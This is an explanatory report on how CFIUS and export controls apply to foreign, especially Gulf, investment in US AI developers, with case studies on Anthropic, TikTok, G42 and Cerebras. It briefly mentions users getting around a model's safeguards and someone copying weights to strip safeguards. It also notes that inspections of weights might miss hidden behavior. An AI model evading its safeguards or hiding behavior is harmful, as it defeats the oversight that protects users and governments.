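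### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Three days later, after reports that users could get around those safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a license before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Because it could not sort its users by nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

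A second letter on June 26 let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

The directive was an export control measure and did not mention investors, as far as is publicly known. It may still have affected them because of the legal authority Lutnick used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One was section 1758, which also appears in the CFIUS definition of critical technologies. The other, a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services, is not part of that definition.

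If section 1758 was a valid basis, the two models were arguably critical technologies for 18 days. Every foreign person needed a license for them, so any foreign investor that signed a covered investment in Anthropic during those days would have had to file with CFIUS unless an exception applied. This follows from the wording of the two sets of rules, but no agency appears to have confirmed it.

There are good arguments on the other side. Section 1758 provides for an interagency process to identify emerging technologies, and it is not publicly known whether agencies completed it for Anthropic's models. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. Earlier controls on emerging technologies had mostly come through published rules, which investors' lawyers could check, whereas a letter to one company does not notify other companies or investors.

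The department's power over access to a model is also in doubt. It said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code or underlying technology, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. A ruling that the department had exceeded its authority would undermine the argument that the models were ever critical technologies, but the withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide.

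Timing can also make it unclear whether an investor must file. Part 800 uses the signing date to decide whether a technology is critical, but it gives no date for deciding whether a license "would be required". A cautious foreign fund that signed on June 20 and closed in August would therefore have filed, even though nobody needed a license by August.

The withdrawal applied only to those two models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that the government could take similar action against future models from any developer. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could also publish a general control for powerful models under a temporary classification. That classification normally carries a regional stability control, so it would probably make the models critical technologies and give investors a clearer rule.

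### Critical technologies a developer may already have

A developer can be subject to the export-license rule even if its commercial models are uncontrolled. A model adapted with classified data would probably fall under the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled military items, because it covers classified technical data. SpaceX is subject to the rule because of its rockets, whether or not xAI's models are controlled.

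Moving sensitive work into a subsidiary does not keep an investment in the parent outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. In an example in the covered investment rule, a foreign company invests in a parent whose wholly owned subsidiary makes a critical technology, and the investment in the parent is covered. If A Federal, Company A's cleared subsidiary, held a classified model, foreign investors in Company A would still have to consider that model when assessing whether CFIUS has jurisdiction.

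Designing chips can also bring a developer under CFIUS jurisdiction. The government controls exports of advanced AI chips for regional stability reasons, and the November 2026 rule restored license requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. A developer that designs such chips for its own data centers could therefore have to file with CFIUS before giving a Gulf fund an observer seat on its board.

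More speculatively, a developer might produce critical technology when it tests a model. Just Security argues that a model's answers can sometimes be controlled technology themselves, for example when staff test whether it can help design a weapon. It is unclear whether generating such answers in a test would mean the developer "produces" or "develops" a critical technology under Part 800. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) advises parties to analyze critical technologies early in a deal. For an AI developer, that analysis should include its tests and internal tools as well as its products.

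### Company A and the observer seat

Suppose the Gulf fund is about to buy its 6 million non-voting shares in Company A, and the Japanese company is about to buy its 9 million voting shares. Company A has 3 million users, of whom 1.5 million have discussed their health with its chatbot. It has not yet built a military version and has no other critical technology.

| Question | Gulf fund with an observer | Gulf fund without an observer | Japanese company with a director |
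|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a foreign person? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it gain control? | No | No | Probably not, with 12 percent of the votes and one director of seven |
| Is Company A a TID US business? | Yes, probably, because of the health data | Yes, probably | Yes, probably |
| Does the investor get a right that counts? | Yes, the observer | No, if it receives only financial information and has no say over user data | Yes, the director |
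| Can CFIUS review the deal? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Must the parties file? | No | No | No |

CFIUS has jurisdiction over the Gulf fund's deal only because the fund would get an observer seat. If the fund gives up the seat before closing and gets no other right that would trigger jurisdiction, it can still buy all 6 million shares outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. If Company A later offers the seat back, that change in rights could itself be a covered investment.

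The answers change if Company A builds a classified model before it signs either deal. The model would probably be a critical technology that needs an export license for both Japan and the Gulf state. The Japanese company would have to file because of its director, and so would the Gulf fund if it kept its observer. If a Gulf state fund instead bought 55 percent of the votes, it would gain control. It would then have to file even without the classified model, because its stake would pass the 25 percent threshold in the foreign-government rule.

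### How the rules change deals without a review

An investor's lawyers can often avoid CFIUS review by changing a few terms in the investment agreement. They drop the observer seat, limit reports to financial information, and add a promise that the investor will receive no material nonpublic technical information. A fund that mainly wants a financial return may lose little from these changes and avoid months of delay. The rules can therefore keep a foreign state out of a developer's boardroom even when no official reviews the agreement.

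This takes few government resources, and it probably affects more deals than CFIUS has staff to examine. But the parties apply the rules to themselves, and nobody outside the deal checks whether they keep their promises. The restrictions also cover only the listed rights, so a fund that might invest another $5 billion in the next round can expect access to the chief executive even if it has no board observer.

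An investor may lawfully give up a right but not secretly keep it. The 2018 act that expanded CFIUS's powers also covers transactions structured to evade review, according to the Treasury Department's summary of the act. If the Gulf fund gave up its board observer but arranged for a friendly director to pass on the board papers, CFIUS could treat the arrangement as evasion. If Company A had a critical technology, CFIUS could also review the deal based solely on the fund's access to technical information. Because CFIUS can review deals that nobody filed, the parties should keep records showing that the investor actually gave up its rights.

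### Convertible notes

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, often at the company's next funding round. Part 800 treats this right to acquire shares later as a form of investment. If a Gulf fund lends Company A $500 million through a convertible note and gets a board observer immediately, CFIUS can review the deal before the note converts.

If the fund gets the observer seat only when its note converts, CFIUS's jurisdiction is less certain. CFIUS considers how soon the note is likely to convert, whether the fund can trigger the conversion, and whether the parties can already tell what shares and rights the fund will receive. CFIUS is more likely to count those rights from the start if the fund can convert the note at any time on fixed terms than if conversion depends on a funding round that may never happen.

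The parties also cannot postpone a mandatory filing by transferring shares first and rights later. Under guidance that Fagan and colleagues describe, the filing deadline for a deal in several stages depends on when the investor first receives its shares, even if its board seat has to wait for CFIUS's approval. A developer short of cash therefore cannot take the money at once and file afterward if filing is mandatory.

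### Computing power in exchange for shares

An investor can pay for shares with computing power instead of cash. Suppose a Gulf cloud company gives Company A $2 billion worth of computing time in return for non-voting shares. The form of payment doesn't affect jurisdiction, so the parties still have to look at the investor's rights.

Those rights may be in the cloud contract rather than the shareholder agreement. For example, the contract might let the cloud company help decide how Company A stores its users' conversations. The covered investment rule lists decisions about the "safekeeping" of sensitive personal data, so a real say in them could make the deal reviewable even without a board seat. If Company A had a critical technology, access to the technical details that the cloud company needed to run the training could also make the deal reviewable.

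The two companies could avoid CFIUS jurisdiction by dropping the shares and signing an ordinary supply contract. A contract without equity is not ordinarily an investment under Part 800, unless it gives the supplier control of the business. Company A might still depend just as heavily on the cloud company, and its model weights might be on the same machines.

### Joint data center ventures

Jurisdiction over a joint data center depends on what each partner contributes. If Company A puts an existing US data center business into a joint venture that a Gulf fund could control, CFIUS can review the venture. If the partners form a new company and build on empty land, the project is usually a "greenfield" investment outside Part 800, because they aren't acquiring an existing US business. CFIUS's separate real estate rules may still apply if the land is near a military base or another sensitive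 site.

A new data center in the Gulf would usually be outside Part 800 too, since the foreign partner acquires no part of a US business. The deal could become a covered transaction if Company A also gave the Gulf partner shares and an observer seat, or moved a US business into the venture. Without such terms, Company A could send a copy of its weights to a data center owned by a foreign state, and CFIUS would have no transaction to review. The 4E091 classification would have required an export license for the largest unpublished models, subject to exceptions, but it has not applied since November 19.

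## The CFIUS review and the conditions it can impose

The law sets a deadline for each stage of a CFIUS review, but many cases take much longer than the deadlines suggest. At the end, CFIUS can clear the deal, clear it with conditions, or send it to the President.

### The timetable

Parties can start with a declaration, a short form with no filing fee. CFIUS has 30 days to respond. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration alone. In 2025 it cleared 66 percent of declarations, down from 78 percent the year before, according to Kirkland & Ellis. It asked for a full notice in another 26 percent, and those parties had to start again on the longer timetable.

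A full notice begins with a review of up to 45 days. If CFIUS needs more time, it can open an investigation of up to 45 more days, and in extraordinary circumstances it can add another 15. If it refers the deal to the President, the President has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. The formal process can therefore take up to 120 days.

CFIUS investigates any deal that could give a foreign government control of a US business, unless officials find that the deal will not harm national security. A Gulf state fund that bought 55 percent of the votes in Company A should therefore expect the process to take the full 90 days. If the fund instead bought non-voting shares and an observer seat, the process might end after 45 days.

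CFIUS's deadlines start running only when it accepts the filing, and they all pause when Congress fails to fund the government, as they did from October 1 to November 12, 2025. Parties can also restart the review by withdrawing a notice and filing it again. They usually do this after CFIUS has told them that the deal poses a risk, because they want more time to consider its proposed conditions. Some practitioners advise companies to allow five or six months in total, according to *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

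Under a rule issued in November 2024, CFIUS can give the parties as little as three business days to respond to proposed conditions and can reject the notice if they miss the deadline, as Dechert explains. An AI developer that has not decided in advance which conditions it could accept may have to decide quickly who can use its models and where it can store them.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

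CFIUS breaks the risk from a deal into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat depends on whether the investor has the intent and ability to cause harm. The vulnerability is whatever someone could exploit in the US business, such as sensitive data or technology. The consequence is the damage to national security if the investor exploited that vulnerability. A hostile investor might pose little risk if it bought into a bakery chain, but even a friendly investor in a weapons laboratory could pose a serious risk if it was careless with what it learned.

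Suppose Company A and the Gulf fund file a notice before the fund buys its 6 million non-voting shares and receives an observer seat. Company A has health-related conversations from 1.5 million users but has not yet built a military model.

CFIUS would first assess the threat from the fund. Government ownership is a concern, but the Gulf state is a US partner and may not want to harm the United States. Officials would probably worry more about who the fund might share information with, because CFIUS also considers an investor's ties to third parties. Gulf funds put about $2.3 billion into Chinese acquisitions and investments in 2023, up from about $100 million the year before, according to figures cited by The Japan Times (2023). At the time, CFIUS was examining several large deals by Abu Dhabi and Saudi funds.

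Officials would therefore ask whether Company A's investor shared staff, computer systems or research projects with Chinese companies. They would also look at the investor's other holdings, since CFIUS lists multiple investments in a single sector among its concerns. A fund with observers at three competing developers could learn more about the direction of AI research than any of those developers knows.

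The vulnerability and consequence depend on what the fund could obtain:

| What the fund might obtain | How it could do so | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for new models | Its observer reads the board papers | A Chinese partner learns which research methods are working |
| Users' health conversations | One of its companies stores the data or maintains the systems | An intelligence service identifies an official with an illness and puts pressure on them |
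| Model weights | One of its companies runs a data center that holds them | Someone copies the model and removes its safeguards |

The observer could get the plans by attending meetings. The weights would be worth far more, but an observer seat gives no access to them. CFIUS would have to check whether the fund had other arrangements with Company A, such as a cloud contract, that gave it access to the weights. If not, officials might be satisfied with limits on what the observer could see.

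CFIUS can impose conditions only for risks that arise from the transaction. If Company A's computer security was already so poor that any competent hacker could steal the weights, the fund's purchase did not cause the problem. CFIUS could stop the fund from making it worse, but it would have a weak basis for ordering a general overhaul of Company A's security.

### Safe harbor and secrecy

When CFIUS clears a deal, the parties receive the safe harbor described earlier, which they can lose if they materially violate a condition. If CFIUS reaches no conclusion on a declaration, the parties may complete the deal, but they receive no safe harbor and CFIUS can review it later. Eleven declarations ended this way in 2025.

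The safe harbor covers only the deal that CFIUS reviewed, so a later change in the investor's rights may need another review.

Filings are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, according to the US Treasury Department's *CFIUS Known Investor Frequently Asked Questions*. This secrecy encourages companies to be candid about their technology and finances, but as a result the public usually learns of an outcome only if the President acts, a company announces it, or someone goes to court. The CFIUS annual report counts mitigation agreements but doesn't name the companies or describe the terms of individual agreements.

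An AI developer could therefore be operating under CFIUS conditions without its customers knowing. Famous cases may also be atypical, because the deals that become public tend to be the ones that caused the most trouble.

### What the conditions change

CFIUS can negotiate conditions with the parties or impose them. Its annual report for 2025 gives examples from that year of conditions affecting a company's board, the investor's rights, access to the company's systems, and the company's supply of products to the government.

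CFIUS can require a board-level security committee and a government-approved security officer, director or observer. Such an observer monitors the company for the government, unlike the Gulf fund's observer, who represents the investor. CFIUS can also bar certain categories of people from certain positions. For example, it might bar a foreign investor's nominees from running an AI developer's security team.

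The strongest measures at this level are proxy agreements and voting trusts, which transfer the investor's votes to people acceptable to the government. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis says the 2025 report was the first to mention proxy agreements explicitly, and reads this as a sign that CFIUS may separate ownership from control in deals it might otherwise have tried to block. An AI developer could therefore be subject to an arrangement familiar from classified contracting even if it has no clearance.

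CFIUS can limit the investor's rights by restricting its communications with the company and requiring approval for visits by foreign nationals. It can also require the investor to get permission before raising its stake or acquiring new rights. This prevents a fund from getting approval for a small passive investment and then gradually gaining influence over several funding rounds. In the most serious cases, the investor has to sell some or all of the business.

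Access conditions are probably the most useful for an AI developer, because its main assets are files that someone can copy. CFIUS can limit transfers of technical information, restrict systems to authorized persons, and require separate computer networks. It can also require certain facilities and equipment to stay in the United States, and require its approval before the company changes where it stores data. Unlike standard FOCI terms, these measures can protect a commercial model that has never held classified information.

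These conditions can also hinder a developer's work. If a developer trains one model across several data centers, a requirement to keep some of them off the shared network could slow training. A list of authorized persons might exclude foreign researchers who know the model best. If CFIUS had to approve suppliers, the developer could lose time whenever it needed a new cloud provider.

The remaining conditions protect the government as a customer. A company may have to guarantee supply for a fixed period, consult officials before certain business decisions, or give the government special rights if the company leaves a line of business. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis reports seeing more supply agreements that the Pentagon monitors.

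A manufacturer can often meet such a guarantee by making the same part for longer, but an AI developer might have to keep an old model running on computers it wanted for a new one, and keep enough staff who understood the old model to fix it. The developer might also find a dangerous fault and want to withdraw the model at once. A sensible guarantee would let the developer suspend a model for safety reasons, provided it promptly notified the agency using the model and helped the agency move to a replacement.

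### How often CFIUS imposes conditions

CFIUS adopted conditions or other mitigation measures for 25 of the notices filed in 2025, or about 12 percent. It cleared 15 of these deals, about 7 percent of all notices, after the parties entered into mitigation agreements. Most of the other 10 involved abandoned deals or temporary protections during a review.

The 7 percent figure slightly understates how often CFIUS imposes conditions, because a deal that parties withdraw and refile counts more than once. Kirkland & Ellis calculates that CFIUS cleared 9 percent of distinct notified deals with mitigation. Neither percentage includes declarations, which usually involve simpler deals. The 15 agreements amount to about 4 percent of the 347 notices and declarations combined.

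In 2024 CFIUS also used mitigation in 25 cases and cleared 16 deals with agreements, so the overall mitigation rate did not change. The rate had already fallen in 2024, before the Trump administration announced its new investment policy, so Dechert warns against crediting the policy with the decline.

The number of notices has also fallen since 2022, but the number of abandoned deals shows no clear trend:

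| Year | Notices | Went to investigation | Withdrawn and refiled | Withdrawn and abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 68 | 12 |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 43 | 14 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 42 | 7 |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 51 | 10 |

In seven of the ten deals abandoned in 2025, CFIUS had either found no adequate conditions or proposed conditions that the parties rejected. The parties abandoned the other three for commercial reasons. CFIUS can thus stop some deals without asking the President to prohibit them. The figures don't include investors who changed their terms to avoid a filing or never made an offer because they expected difficulty.

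Most deals still go through without conditions. CFIUS approved more than 90 percent of the transactions it reviewed over five years, according to the US Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). It approved about 70 percent in the first stage. These figures cover every type of business, and CFIUS publishes no separate rate for AI developers.

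### The America First Investment Policy

On February 21, 2025, President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum meant to attract more investment from allies and partners while restricting investment in strategic industries by foreign adversaries, especially China. The list of adversaries, discussed in Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), includes no Gulf Arab state.

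In the memorandum, Trump asked CFIUS to create a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries who want to buy into advanced technology businesses. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that these investors include sovereign wealth funds but would have to avoid partnering with US adversaries. He also welcomed passive investment from all foreign investors, as ThinkSet Magazine points out. Passive investors get neither technical information nor a role in governance.

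Under the policy, a Gulf fund can therefore invest passively in an AI developer with the administration's encouragement, or it can seek a more active role and try to show that it keeps its distance from China. The second option is harder for a fund with Chinese investments or business partners.

The memorandum also objects to mitigation agreements that are too bureaucratic, complex and open-ended. It favors specific actions that a company can finish within a set time over permanent and expensive compliance duties. The promise to stop using open-ended agreements applies only to investments from adversary countries, which the administration would often rather block, but Dechert expects the policy to encourage narrower conditions more generally.

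This preference suits some risks at an AI developer better than others. A company can delete an investor's account, move a database to the United States or cancel a technical briefing, and then show officials that it has done so. But it cannot protect its model weights with a one-time measure, because it keeps training new models and hiring new staff. If an investor could use its position to get access at any time, the restriction has to last as long as the investor holds that position.

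### The Known Investor Program

The Treasury is turning the proposed fast track into the Known Investor Program. Frequent investors would give CFIUS detailed information about their owners, directors and business ties before they had a deal to file. CFIUS could then spend less time on those questions when they filed one.

The program is not yet open to investors generally. The Treasury began a pilot in 2025 with a small group of investors whose names it keeps confidential, and asked for public comments in February 2026. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in September that officials expected to launch the full program in 2027.

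The Treasury has proposed, but not finalized, a list of eligibility tests. An investor would have to meet these conditions, among others:

- It has filed at least three separate deals with CFIUS in the past three years, and at least one ended in clearance or in a declaration on which CFIUS could not reach a conclusion.
- It expects to file another within 12 months.
- CFIUS has not notified it in the past five years of a material misstatement or a violation of a material condition.
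- No adversary government owns more than 10 percent of it or can appoint one of its directors.
- None of its directors or officers is a national of an adversary country or mainly based in one.
- It does not knowingly use equipment from companies on certain US government blacklists.

No test excludes Gulf funds as a group. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Officials Weigh Fast-Tracking Deals With Gulf Wealth Funds* (2025) reported early discussions about giving the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar special status, but the published proposal does not include it, so each fund would have to qualify separately.

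The filing requirement favors investors from the UAE, who appeared in 61 notices and 15 declarations from 2023 to 2025. Saudi investors appeared in 10 notices and 6 declarations, and Qatari investors in 5 notices and 2 declarations. Some of these were refilings, and CFIUS does not name the funds involved. Even so, few Qatari investors can have filed for three separate deals.

The equipment test could be a bigger obstacle. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei is on one of the blacklists, and its products are common in the Gulf. As drafted, the rule would exclude a fund that knowingly used Huawei network equipment in its own offices. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report critical of Trump's dealings with the UAE, says that Huawei helped build the infrastructure of G42, the AI company that co-founded MGX. That would not necessarily disqualify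 MGX, because the test covers the investor and any affiliates it includes in its application, and MGX could leave G42 out.

This gap matters because CFIUS wants to know whether sensitive information could pass from an investor to a Chinese company. A fund might have no Chinese directors and computers that raise no concerns, but have a sister company that works closely with Chinese suppliers. The longer questionnaire might reveal such links, but the eligibility tests could miss them.

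Gulf investors have wanted faster approvals for years. *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals* (Martin, 2026) describes their complaints about slow reviews and unexplained decisions. The governor of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund said in 2025 that restrictions had kept it from investing much more in the United States.

The program may disappoint investors. The US Treasury Department makes clear that taking part would not guarantee approval. Early information about an investor mainly speeds up the analysis of the threat, and CFIUS would still have to study the particular developer and what the investor could learn there. The law firm Freshfields expects participants to face the same chance of mitigation as everyone else. A fund that CFIUS already knows well might therefore do a lot of extra paperwork to save a little time.

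### The US Steel golden share

The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed in 2023 to buy US Steel for about $14 billion. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new CFIUS review, then allowed the deal in June after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a golden share. A golden share gives its holder powers over a company beyond those of ordinary shareholders.

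Under the terms the companies announced, the government can appoint one independent director. Most of US Steel's directors, its chief executive and other key managers must be US citizens. US Steel also needs the government's consent to:

- reduce the investments promised in the agreement
- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- move its legal home outside the United States
- transfer production or jobs outside the country
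- buy competing businesses in the United States
- make certain decisions about closing or idling its US plants

A typical security agreement keeps a foreign owner away from sensitive information. The golden share also gives the government a say in jobs, investment and the location of factories. It has no expiry date, though the 2025 policy discourages open-ended arrangements. The administration can answer that Japan is an ally and that the policy's firmest language concerns adversaries.

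In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to press reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company reversed its decision. The government could thus use its consent rights to change management's plans without a new CFIUS case.

A similar share in an AI developer might require government consent before the company moved its research abroad, closed its government business or sold its most advanced model. Such powers would be far more intrusive than a limit on a foreign observer. CFIUS would have trouble connecting them to a small minority investment, because the investor could not make any of those decisions. The US Steel deal, by contrast, involved a complete foreign takeover, intense political pressure and a buyer willing to accept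 unusual terms to win approval.

### TikTok from the draft agreement to the joint venture

TikTok's case is closer to AI because the government worried about user data and a constantly changing algorithm. In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based video app with many users in the United States, without filing with CFIUS. It then merged the app into TikTok, and CFIUS later opened a review. In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the assets that supported TikTok in the United States, but ByteDance challenged the order in court and negotiations continued under Biden.

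In August 2022 ByteDance submitted a draft agreement of about 90 pages. It proposed a separate subsidiary, TikTok US Data Security, to hold Americans' data and manage sensitive operations. The subsidiary's directors would need government approval. The American software company Oracle would store the data and inspect TikTok's code. The government could have TikTok suspended in the United States if ByteDance broke certain terms.

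This would have given officials extensive power over how TikTok operated, but they decided it was not enough. According to a December 2024 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, they objected that some American data could still go to China and that ByteDance's executives could still influence the US business. They also doubted that they could detect violations. TikTok's software had about 2 billion lines of code, and Oracle estimated that a review would take three years, during which engineers would keep changing the code.

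TikTok said it had already spent more than $2 billion on the plan. It argued that the agreement addressed the risks and that officials had stopped negotiating seriously. The court accepted that officials could reasonably refuse to rely on a company they did not trust to follow the terms, so it did not have to decide whether the agreement would have worked perfectly.

Congress then bypassed CFIUS by passing a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban from app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement, and in September he approved the outline of a sale.

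The joint venture began work in January 2026. Oracle, MGX and the American investment firm Silver Lake each own 15 percent, while ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. Most of the seven directors are American. The venture is responsible for US user data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm, which it retrains on American data. ByteDance's global business still runs advertising and online shopping.

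The sale reduced ByteDance's ownership but did not remove foreign investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, holds a stake and has a representative on the board. Senate Banking Democrats criticize the stake because of the fund's connection with the UAE's national security adviser. The administration evidently considered MGX an acceptable replacement for part of the Chinese company's stake.

An AI developer would pose the same inspection problem as TikTok, and in some ways a harder one. Engineers can read a program's code and at least try to work out what each part does, but they can't read model weights that way, so outside inspectors would have to rely on tests that might miss hidden behavior. If CFIUS distrusted an investor that could alter the weights, removing that access would be better than relying on later inspections.

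### Three conditions for Company A

Suppose CFIUS decides that the Gulf fund can buy its shares and send an observer to Company A's board, but wants protection against leaks and growing influence. It might propose these three conditions:

| Draft condition | Cost to Company A | Cost to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| The observer may attend only financial discussions and may not share board materials with other companies linked to the Gulf state. A government-approved officer checks the materials first. | The officer's salary, and slower preparation for meetings | It learns less about future models and cannot help sister companies with what it hears |
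| Company A keeps its unpublished weights and users' health conversations in the United States, on networks closed to the fund's companies. It may move them only if CFIUS does not object. | It cannot freely run its models in foreign data centers, and may lose customers who need local service | Its own cloud companies may lose Company A's business |
| The fund may buy enough shares to keep its current percentage, but needs CFIUS approval for a larger stake, voting shares or a director. | It may have to close a funding round without the fund's extra money | It may miss an attractive price while it waits for approval |

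The second condition is the most expensive. If Company A had planned to build a data center in the Gulf, the restriction could defeat much of the investment's commercial purpose. Company A could ask CFIUS to limit the restriction to the newest models and allow older ones abroad. That would preserve more foreign sales, but both sides would have to agree on when a model was old enough to move.

A supply guarantee would be harder to justify here. The fund has no votes and cannot make Company A stop serving the government, so its purchase creates little supply risk. If the fund wanted 55 percent of the votes, a guarantee would make more sense.

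All three conditions should end when the fund sells its shares. Company A might also ask for a review after three years, since restrictions written for today's models could become pointless or inadequate. This would bring the agreement closer to the 2025 policy and keep protection in place while the fund still had an observer.

The fund could avoid the three conditions by giving up the observer seat before it invested, because CFIUS would then probably have no jurisdiction to impose them. Keeping the observer out of the boardroom could therefore leave the government unable to protect the weights through CFIUS.

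## What the US government has decided about Gulf capital in AI companies

CFIUS keeps its cases secret, so most of what the public knows about Gulf investment in AI companies comes from a few deals revealed by leaks, a bankruptcy and stock market filings. The government made a Saudi fund sell its shares in one of these deals, and cleared an Emirati purchase in another after the buyer agreed to take non-voting shares. The government does not appear to have announced any decision on Gulf funds' largest stakes, which are in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

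### The Saudi stake in Rain

Rain AI is a Silicon Valley startup that designs AI chips inspired by the brain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was an early investor. Prosperity7, a venture fund controlled by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in Rain's $25 million funding round in 2022.

CFIUS later reviewed the investment and told Prosperity7 to unwind it, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investor. CFIUS would not discuss the case, and neither Rain nor Prosperity7 answered Bloomberg's questions.

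The US government was apparently concerned about China. Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector, and the United States had banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to Chinese buyers. Rain's designs might have helped a Chinese company make its own, although the technology was still at an early stage. Bloomberg does not report how large the Saudi stake was or whether it came with a board seat, so it is unclear which of the fund's rights gave CFIUS jurisdiction.

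The law would have required President Biden to announce an order prohibiting the deal, and he announced none. Prosperity7 evidently sold because CFIUS told it to. CFIUS was thus willing to undo a completed investment of less than $25 million in a little-known company.

### FTX's Anthropic shares

In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for a stake of about 8 percent in the company, and its executives cited national security, according to The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*, which summarizes a CNBC report based on anonymous sources. There was no reported order from the government to exclude them. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought the shares for $500 million three years earlier, and its administrators wanted to sell them after FTX collapsed.

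Anthropic's founders had the right to vet buyers of FTX's stake in the company, and they refused Saudi Arabia. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* connects the refusal to Saudi Arabia's relations with China and its human rights record, including the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. But the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala remained a potential buyer, and one of its companies then agreed to buy the largest part of the stake for about $500 million.

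The refusal cost Anthropic very little, because FTX was selling existing shares and the proceeds went to FTX's creditors whoever the buyer was. A year later, Anthropic was looking for new money for itself and changed its mind about Gulf investors.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

US money also went to the Gulf in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that had just co-founded MGX. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) describes G42 as overseen by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed.

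The government's power came from export controls rather than CFIUS, which had nothing to review because no foreign investor was buying into a US business. Microsoft needed licenses from the Commerce Department to ship advanced chips to its data centers in the UAE, and officials worried that G42's Chinese partners might get access to American technology.

The companies responded with an unusual contract, which Microsoft (2024) described at the time as a binding agreement that gave assurances to the US and UAE governments. Although it is called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, Microsoft (2025) later made clear that the parties are two companies. They drafted it in consultation with both governments and with Republicans and Democrats in Congress. It commits them to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer and data protection,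 and to check who their customers are.

Microsoft's account does not mention any US government right to enforce the contract. If G42 broke it, Microsoft could presumably sue, and the Commerce Department could refuse further licenses, which is probably the stronger threat. Under Biden, Microsoft obtained licenses that let it build up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400, under updated security requirements.

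Accounts differ on how much G42 changed. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman and a critic of the company, said in 2024 that he was glad it had reduced its investments in Chinese companies. *To Beat China, America Must Balance AI Innovation with National Security*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that Microsoft narrowed its side of the deal to leasing AI products, while G42 did nothing to address the risk that it might share American technology. Senate Banking Democrats cite reports that G42's Chinese holdings went to a new investment firm that is also in Abu Dhabi.

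### G42 and the chipmaker Cerebras

Cerebras, a California company, makes AI chips and competes with Nvidia. G42 bought about 1 percent of it for $40 million in 2021 and became its largest customer. G42 provided 83 percent of Cerebras' revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024, according to the *Risk Factors* chapter of the prospectus Cerebras filed in September 2024, when it first tried to go public.

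G42 had agreed to buy another $335 million of Cerebras shares by April 2025. The purchase would have given G42 more than 5 percent of Cerebras, according to XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*. The two companies voluntarily notified CFIUS, which was concerned about G42's past ties to Huawei, as EnterpriseAM reported.

The companies then changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares and asked to withdraw their notice. They argued that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over a sale of non-voting shares, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. That argument is only partly right, because a board observer seat or access to chip technology could still have made the deal a covered investment. G42 was also a close technical partner, so CFIUS had reason to look at what G42 received besides the shares.

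The review delayed the stock market listing for months. On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the deal and that the company had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The announcement, as reported, included no conditions, so the only known change to G42's rights is the loss of its votes, which the companies had proposed themselves.

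G42 seems never to have completed the purchase. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), a later version of its prospectus, lists no non-voting common shares outstanding at the end of 2025. It also records a $363 million gain on a "forward contract liability", an obligation to sell shares later at a price already agreed. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* attributes the gain to the end of the G42 contract.

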